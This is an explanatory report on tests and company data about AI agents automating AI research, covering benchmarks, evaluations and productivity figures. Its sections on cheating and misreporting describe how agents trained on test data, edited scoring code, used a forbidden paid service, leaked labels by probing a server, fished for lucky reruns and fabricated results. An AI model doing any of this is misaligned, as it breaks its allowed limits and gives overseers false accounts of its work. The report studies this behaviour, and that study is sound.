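The agent won only on tool calls, where the model mainly has to learn an exact format. Rank and colleagues had already found similar wins. In their tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on tool calls, compared with 67 per cent for Google's official version. Rank and colleagues also count a result of 33 per cent against 31 on GPQA as a win, but with 448 questions the standard error of one score is about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be luck.

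In the comparison with official versions, each side has an advantage. Developers may use thousands of hours of processor time, while the agent has ten hours. But the agent makes a separate model for every benchmark, whereas developers need one model that can hold a conversation, write code, follow safety rules and do much else. PostTrainBench does not measure losses on other tasks, such as the decline in mathematics in *ParetoRSI-Gym*.

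Few of the agents tried anything unusual. In the original tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort on data and settings, and many stopped after two or three hours although they had ten.

### How agents cheated

The agents generally understood the rules, and several wrote in their notes that they must not train on test questions. But a language model that audited the runs flagged 23 cases of contaminated data or forbidden models across five agents.

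MiniMax M2.5 loaded all the GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its scripts, and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to recognise. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work after several failed training attempts. An earlier agent had edited the scoring software.

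GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which allowed agents to use their key to OpenAI's paid service only for scoring. Two and a half hours into a run, the agent wrote that it was not allowed to use the service to generate training data. About seven hours in, after a series of poor results, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the agent's context by then.

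Some violations may have been mistakes. The public BFCL dataset has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. A flagged run gets only the base model's score, so the 89 per cent on BFCL should come from a run that passed the audit. The audit can miss violations, though, especially when an agent rewrites test questions instead of copying them.

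Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. In July 2026 the team released version 1.1, which they designed to make cheating harder.

### Training a model to train models

Most of the agents in these tests are general-purpose models, but Gao and colleagues trained two fairly small models specifically to do post-training. They turned datasets from research papers and a public testing platform into 281 practice tasks, which stronger models then attempted. The researchers removed sessions that ended without a better model, as well as those that showed cheating or bad habits, such as repeatedly changing settings without looking at any wrong answers. They fine-tuned the two models on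 the remaining 324 sessions.

Fine-tuning raised the larger model, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 under the same conditions. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model failed to complete a single training run on 13 of the 28 tasks, often because its scripts did not work. Afterwards, it completed at least one on every task. Much of the gain therefore came from basic competence, such as learning to set the special token that tells a model to end its answer. Without that token, a newly trained model may keep writing indefinitely.

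Gao and colleagues also downloaded datasets in advance, including some that other agents had used in published runs, so the agent had less searching to do. This probably had little effect on the result, because GPT-5.5 had the same help and scored almost the same as on the official leaderboard (27.2).

The choice of training sessions had a large effect. On a shorter version of the benchmark with 12 tasks, the model scored 53.3 when the researchers removed both the badly conducted sessions and the unsuccessful ones. It scored 30.7 when they removed only the badly conducted ones, and 26.1 when they removed only the unsuccessful ones. The method was limited by the stronger models, which rarely improved a model's results on hard mathematics. This left few successful mathematics sessions to learn from, and the fine-tuned model did poorly on AIME.

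This system makes one model better at improving others, which is one requirement for recursive self-improvement. But all the models it improved on PostTrainBench were much smaller than itself. Gao and colleagues have not yet used it to train its own successor.

### Why a quick, reliable score suits agents

About one in 35 of the autoresearch experiments gave an improvement, which is a good rate when each experiment takes five minutes. If each took a week, the same 700 experiments would take more than 13 years and give a useful change about every eight months. An agent can make up for modest judgement by trying many changes, but only if each experiment is quick.

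The score also has to be reliable enough to detect small gains. Suppose that identical training runs give scores that vary with a standard deviation of σ, and that a change truly improves the score by d. If the agent runs each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the true gain to be at least twice that,

n ≥ 8(σ/d)²

Detecting a gain as large as σ takes 8 runs of each version, and detecting one half as large takes 32. At five minutes per run, the 64 runs in the second case take less than six hours, but nobody can repeat the full pretraining of a leading model 64 times to test one change.

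Karpathy expects companies to get around this by having many agents tune small models, then trying the best ideas on larger and larger ones. He calls extending this to leading models "just engineering", although his training code had only 630 lines and the code for leading models is far longer. The plan depends on improvements in small models carrying over to large ones. The 20 autoresearch changes carried over to a somewhat larger model, but ASI-Arch's top designs did not keep their lead when retrained at a larger size.

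People also chose the goal and the scoring method in all of these tests, so a high score is little evidence that an agent can find a research problem worth working on. When Anthropic's staff began to use Mythos Preview, the model with the 52-fold speed-up, some credited it with major research contributions of its own. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, which quotes Anthropic's report on the model, those early claims did not hold up.

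## Tests of open-ended machine learning research

Testers can check a claimed speed-up by running the code and timing it. A claim that an agent has invented a useful training method is much harder to check, because the method may have been in its training data. If it was, the agent has shown that it can implement the method, but not that it can invent one. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing a task whose solution is unpublished or newer than the model's training data, but the task only works until the next generation of models trains on newer text.

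Judging novelty also takes experts, whose time is scarce. The easiest way to get their judgment is to submit an agent's paper to a conference for blind review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

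### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana AI, carries out a whole research project by itself, from proposing an idea through running a branching tree of experiments to writing the paper. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

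Workshops are much less selective than the conferences that host them, and this one accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted, so one acceptance out of three was slightly below average. Even if each paper had only a 35 per cent chance, half the average, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 1 − 0.65³, or about 73 per cent. Still, the result shows that by 2025 an agent could write a paper that reviewers took for ordinary workshop research.

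The company Intology reported a more impressive acceptance, of a paper by its system Zochi at the main ACL conference in 2025, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Results look worse in larger samples, and none of the 117 agent-written papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reached the standard of a top venue.

### InnovationEval

For its InnovationEval test, the research group Epoch AI chose a published training method and checked whether agents that had never seen it could find something as good. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

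The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026. When a model learns to program by reinforcement learning, it usually gets one number per attempt, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. That number doesn't show which part of the program was wrong, although the error message often does. SDPO uses the message to make the model its own teacher. With the message added to its context, the model recalculates its predictions for each token of the failed attempt. Training then corrects the model token by token, so that it makes similar predictions without the message.

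Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Epoch expressed each agent's gain over the baseline as a share of SDPO's gain.

Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Sol's method gave a small improvement, on a generous reading 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but made training much slower. The improvement apparently came from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

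An example with invented numbers shows why training time matters. Suppose that after ten hours of training the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. A new method that scores 53.5 achieves 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If it needs fifteen hours to reach that score and scores only 51.5 after ten, its share at equal training time is 15 per cent. Epoch's figure for Sol at similar training times was also 15 per cent, but that figure excludes the part of the gain that Epoch ruled outside the task, so slower training does not explain the whole drop from 35 per cent.

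The excluded gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones, which the agents did when they struggled to make progress. Both agents recognised in their working notes that this would inflate their scores, but did it anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its final write-up briefly mentioned the reruns for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much of it was deliberate and how much was confusion.

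The write-ups were also misleading about novelty. They explained the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work the agents had drawn on. A researcher who relied on either write-up would have believed the project had succeeded.

### When the models knew the answer

While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could no longer test whether agents using these models could invent the paper's idea, but it could now test whether they could make a known idea work.

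GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO when it explained where its own method came from. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The change it then presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the score in the original paper, so Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. Human researchers often have trouble reproducing a paper too, so it would help to know how people do with the same text and budget.

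InnovationEval has covered only one innovation so far. Its standard is also demanding, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many human projects with similar resources produce nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the model's result may understate what Anthropic's models can do.

As of early December 2026, Epoch does not appear to have published an InnovationEval result for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models. It has tested both on different tasks, taken from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Owen and Bye describe progress on tasks like InnovationEval's as exceptionally fast, so results from the summer may already be out of date.

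### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of memory by using unpublished papers. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if reviewing for NeurIPS. They call this a shadow evaluation. The graders had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in more depth than a reviewer with a few hours.

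One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed from the data it was trained on.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents. It had six days for each paper, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for its own model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, and full internet access. It could start sub-agents and get reviews of its drafts from a sub-agent and three outside AI tools. People stepped in to work around a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

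The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tables a 1. Twelve of the study's collaborators had forecast the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

The agent handled the engineering much better than the collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this thought the agent would get stuck in errors it could not fix. Instead, it reviewed the literature, repaired its computing environment when rented processors kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agent's problems began after those hypotheses failed, and Kirgis and colleagues sort them into five types.

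1. Poor judgement of what is publishable. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. In the work on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
2. Uncreative responses to criticism. When reviews exposed a weak experiment, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, where a researcher might have designed a stronger test.
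3. Failure to start again. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but never returned to looking for a method that worked.
4. Poor use of time and money. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.
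5. Drift from instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also found untrustworthy on its own. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research more reliably than agents can avoid producing it, developers could use the reviews as a reward in training. The evidence that AI reviewers can do this is weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same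 record.

The researchers repeated the work on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program, to find out whether OpenClaw was the problem. This agent made better use of real data but again contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one at a larger scale.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the lead researchers are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They disclose this bias and have released the reviews and most of the other records. The original authors had far more time and computing power than the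 agents, but this probably made little difference, since the agents left money unspent and the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a very different result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their problem comes from AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are worse than the systems' own. In the small-scale version of this problem, a weak model labels data and a stronger model learns from the labels. The researchers asked agents to find training methods that help the stronger model overcome the weak model's mistakes.

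The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student 4 billion. The score, called the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w)

where w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a is its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels with the new method. If w were 60 per cent and s were 80, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4.

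Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and shared their findings and code. According to Anthropic, model calls and training together cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

One of the agents' methods estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student leans towards the same answer. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method then uses the student's improved predictions to estimate the errors again. This method had a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though they had expected several of the directions to fail.

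People did some of the work that the shadow evaluations left to the agent. They chose a numerical measure for a vague worry about future AI, built the datasets and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few and ended with a lower score. But more detailed guidance made results worse. In early trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could run a small experiment first and change their plans.

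The agents also raised their scores in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. A server held the correct test labels and returned only a score. Agents worked out the labels of the five questions they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. They also tried many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score well. On a programming task where the student was supposed to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code instead.

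Because submissions were unlimited, 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. But luck and a few leaked labels probably don't explain most of the gain from 0.23, and part of that gain carried over to new data. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

A test on a production model was less successful. The team applied the method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's training system and data about which answers people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, and they did not try the obvious refinements. They also note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with. Moving a method to a new setting therefore takes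 further research, and in this case people did that research.

In August, Anthropic (2026) published a follow-up in which agents looked for training methods that make models less deceptive. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, but that model had only 9 billion weights, so it is unclear whether such methods work in production. The agents' best ideas beat the average idea from experienced researchers, though comparing best with average favours the agents.

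### Reports of work that agents did not do

The studies disagree about how far people can trust an agent's account of its own research. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code from their runs and found no significant reward hacking. Sub-agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the agent in charge, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. It also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

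This is the opposite of what Owen and Bye found, even though both studies included GPT-5.6 Sol. One likely reason is that the agents had different goals. In InnovationEval, they had to beat a target score, and a lucky rerun could raise their own. In a shadow evaluation, there was no single score to raise, and graders would read the argument closely.

Agents can also mislead when experts judge the work. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports on a test called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments that never took place. The questions were not specifically about machine learning, but invented experiments would do the same damage in that field. OpenAI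 acknowledged cases of GPT-5.6 "fabricating research results", according to R&D World, and METR detected more cheating by Sol in its software tests than by any other public model it had evaluated.

This behaviour makes delegating research less useful. Agents can write papers far faster than people can check them, but if a fair share of the results are inflated, people have to check all of them.

### Why the results differ

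The table sets out the three studies that compared agents most directly with human researchers.

| | Wen and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Train a strong model on a weak model's labels | Invent a post-training method | Answer the question of an unpublished paper |
| Score | Automatic, with unlimited submissions | Automatic, then checked by researchers | Grades from the paper's authors |
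| Budget | Nine agents, five days, $18,000 | 3,000 processor-hours per agent | Six days, $3,000 for model calls, plus processor time |
| Human comparison | Two people tuning known methods for a week | A successful published method | A paper that took months |
| Result | 0.97 against 0.23 | At most 15% of the published gain | Two rejections |

An automatic score helps, for the same reasons as in autoresearch, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in InnovationEval had one too. The human work used for comparison matters at least as much. Wen and colleagues compared their agents with two people who spent a week tuning existing methods. At eight hours a day, the two would have worked about 112 hours in total, against the agents' 800. The agents also started with the code for the human baselines and were free to invent new methods. InnovationEval's agents had to match a new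 method good enough to publish. A week of human tuning might also have fallen well short of SDPO, and months of human work on the weak-to-strong problem might have raised the human score of 0.23 considerably.

The number of attempts probably also mattered. Each training run in the weak-to-strong study took less than two hours, which left time for many runs. People had also assigned the nine agents different directions, so one agent that stuck with a poor idea did little harm. In the shadow evaluations, a single agent chose the direction, and settling on one too early committed the whole project to it.

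Two benchmarks fall between these studies in how much they leave the agent to decide. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 20 tasks in language model research, such as filtering data or designing a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent must produce something that runs, and the benchmark assesses its correctness and performance. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) leaves more to the agent, which devises its own experiments and measurements with twelve hours and access to H100 processors. It reports that all five models that took its 25 machine learning challenges fell below the target.

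Wen and colleagues doubt that agents need good research judgement to be useful. If all that matters is whether a direction works out, many agents trying varied directions may do as well as one researcher with good judgement. The main job left for people would then be designing reliable scores. The shadow evaluations suggest a limit to this argument, because somebody still has to decide what evidence would answer the question, and the agents were worst at that. A fair test would be to repeat a shadow evaluation with nine agents, each assigned a different direction.

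The answer matters for AI R&D automation only to the extent that progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of that progress does. If most of the work is improving well-defined scores, the weak-to-strong result is the better guide to what agents can already take over, provided the agents' methods can be made to work on production models.

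## What AI companies report about their own research

Staff at leading AI companies use agents every day to build new models, so the companies can observe agents doing the work that tests only imitate. The figures they publish measure activity (the amount of work agents do, such as the hours they run), output (such as working code or completed experiments) or research progress (better models, or a lower cost of making them). An agent that spends all night testing a poor idea adds to activity and output, but the next model may be no better. Most of the published figures measure activity or output.

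### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, and many agents can run at once. The unit measures running time, so five hours that an agent spends on a failed approach count as much as five hours on a successful one, although Kahn (2026) calls it "research output" in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

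The ratio of the agents' total running time to total human labour was still below 1 before June, so it more than tripled over the summer. But use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A small group of heavy users may therefore account for much of the 3.1 ratio. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

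In August, the number of experiments per person at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the same period. If a company doubles its processors, its researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same size without agents. OpenAI mentions this problem but does not separate the two effects. It could do so by giving similar researchers equal computing power and letting only some of them use agents.

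One episode suggests that processors were in short supply. On 7 August, new security rules restricted experiments with Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. Over the next week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly offset about 85 per cent of that drop by using more processors for other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. If processors are the main limit, agents that write code faster will speed up research by less than the growth in code suggests.

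### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it now reports that it has reached this goal. It defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system does not have to choose its own research questions. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that would do so by March 2028.

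The intern still needs a lot of direction. Over the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition. An AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include many open-ended ones.

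High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the agents generate. The amount of text is an imperfect measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. Still, the finding is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

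Agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting at OpenAI. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI also tests its models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent (32 of 41), which is better than the previous model but below the level OpenAI associates with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

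### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 per cent of new code at Google. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

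Anthropic's two figures imply that the code not credited to Claude could amount to as much as 1.6 times an engineer's 2024 output (20 per cent of eight times that output). Engineers are probably not typing more code than before, and Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that was not recorded as such. Claude's share is therefore probably higher than 80 per cent.

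Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More lines do not always make a better program, and some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of salary, because it would probably have left most of the errors unfixed.

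A staff survey comes closer to measuring output. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

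Even a true fourfold gain in individual output would not make research four times as fast. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers, the part of the work that is not sped up limits the overall gain. If half the work becomes four times as fast, the overall pace rises only 1.6 times. To double the overall pace, the fourfold speedup would have to cover two thirds of the work. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. For Mythos Preview, the company estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled.

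Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Anthropic's success rates are not comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks in which people stepped in. Both companies use an AI system to judge success.

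### The study of 129 research decisions

Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It selected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem such as why a model did badly on a benchmark, took a detour that delayed the work. The model being tested received the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, rated whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the proposal better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

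Choosing moments when the person went wrong strongly favours the model. Suppose a person and a model each choose well 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. When the person has chosen badly, the model still chooses well 80 per cent of the time, so it wins 90 per cent of these comparisons if the judge splits ties evenly. When the person has chosen well, the model can at best tie, and it wins 40 per cent. A score of 64 per cent on the person's mistakes is therefore not evidence that the model has better judgement overall.

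Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models' proposals were better in only about 20 per cent of them. If that rate also holds for Mythos Preview, its proposals would be better more than half the time only in a sample where the researchers had gone wrong in at least 68 per cent of the moments.

The models may also have scored higher because the judge had information showing that the researcher's direction had caused a delay. Nobody had tried the model's proposal, which might have failed too. The 13-point rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the rise is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

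### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, led to a measured saving in training a leading model. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly changes those parts and uses the code to score each new version.

1. It selects earlier versions of the program from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
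2. Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The scoring code runs each new version, often on easy cases first so that bad versions fail cheaply.
4. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps a variety of designs so that the search does not settle on one too early.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a processor. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting them into blocks. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

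The gap between the two figures is another example of Amdahl's law. A kernel that is 23 per cent faster saves about 19 per cent of its own running time. Since this cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of that total, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent. One per cent of a very expensive training run is still a lot of money. Google also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

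These changes worked in production, unlike the weak-to-strong training method that Anthropic's agents developed. Improving a kernel was also much better suited to automation, because a kernel's speed is quick to measure and its answers are easy to check. People had already identified the kernel as worth improving. AlphaEvolve has since produced results in mathematics. In November 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported that, across 67 problems, the system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

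Published examples of AI contributing to research are likely to be the successful ones. METR (2026) warns that this bias makes the examples hard to generalise from, and that AI's contributions are also hard to weigh against human effort.

### Whether progress has doubled

A direct test of research progress is whether models now improve faster than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement that the company could attribute to AI. Anthropic tracks the pace partly with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on this index and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Anthropic interprets the large jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time increase, after which progress continued at about the old rate.

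An index of this kind cannot settle the question by itself, because models also improve when companies buy more processors and hire more researchers. Analysts have to estimate those effects before they can credit the rest of the improvement to AI. METR adds that the index can show acceleration only after a new model exists. Anthropic likewise says it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration, and it has removed many of its other indicators from the public version of its August risk report.

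Anthropic also tests whether a model could replace its research staff. In a test called CoBench, the model receives the code, logs and internal messages from a past moment in the company's history and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers fully would score at least 85 per cent. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores, apparently on this test, of 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for an unreleased model. Even a score of 85 would not prove that a model could replace the staff, because CoBench does not test whether a model can choose new problems to work on.

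In daily use, Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, or repeated actions that were not working. METR tested it before release and found that it did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging arguments. METR concluded that the model would noticeably accelerate researchers' work but probably could not reliably automate frontier projects that last several weeks. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview.

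### The stages that remain with people

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve. OpenAI used the categories to classify its agents' work, and they also help to organise the other evidence.

| Category | Typical work | What the companies report |
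|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose projects and allocate resources | People set the priorities at OpenAI, and agents do little high-level planning |
| Design | Develop ideas and write specifications | Anthropic finds large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals |
| Build | Write code and prepare data | Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code |
| Run | Start and monitor training | OpenAI's agents do notably more monitoring than in January |
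| Analyse | Explain results and failures | GPT-6 Astra scored 78 per cent on OpenAI's research bugs |
| Communicate | Report findings and decisions | OpenAI's agents do more of this, but the company gives no measure of quality |

Epoch AI rates the automation of each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Based on the companies' accounts, much of their coding would rate near level 4 and their choice of projects far lower.

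Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. An average over all sixty tasks could also be misleading, because a few tasks that only people can do may delay all the others. The list describes how people do research now, and future AI systems might work differently. For example, they may not need to write memos if they can share results another way.

### The data that outsiders lack

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what effects this has. Companies already publish some of these measures, such as benchmark results and staff surveys. Several of the others would help answer questions that the published figures leave open.

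If a company gave its own AI agents a growing share of its computing power, that would suggest the agents are doing more of its research. A rise in the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of salaries would be similar evidence, although the company may simply be training larger models. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether they have moved from writing code to checking it.

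A more direct measure of progress is how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same score. If it needs half as much as a year earlier, its methods have become twice as efficient. This measure excludes the effect of using more processors, but not of hiring more people. It would also miss advances that let models do something new.

Companies could also report how often AI-written code or analysis turns out to be faulty, and separate the work that people checked closely from the rest. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether a rise in merged code comes with a rise in undetected errors. Companies could also list the actions that agents may take without approval. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, because agents may speed up work on more capable models faster than work on making them safe.

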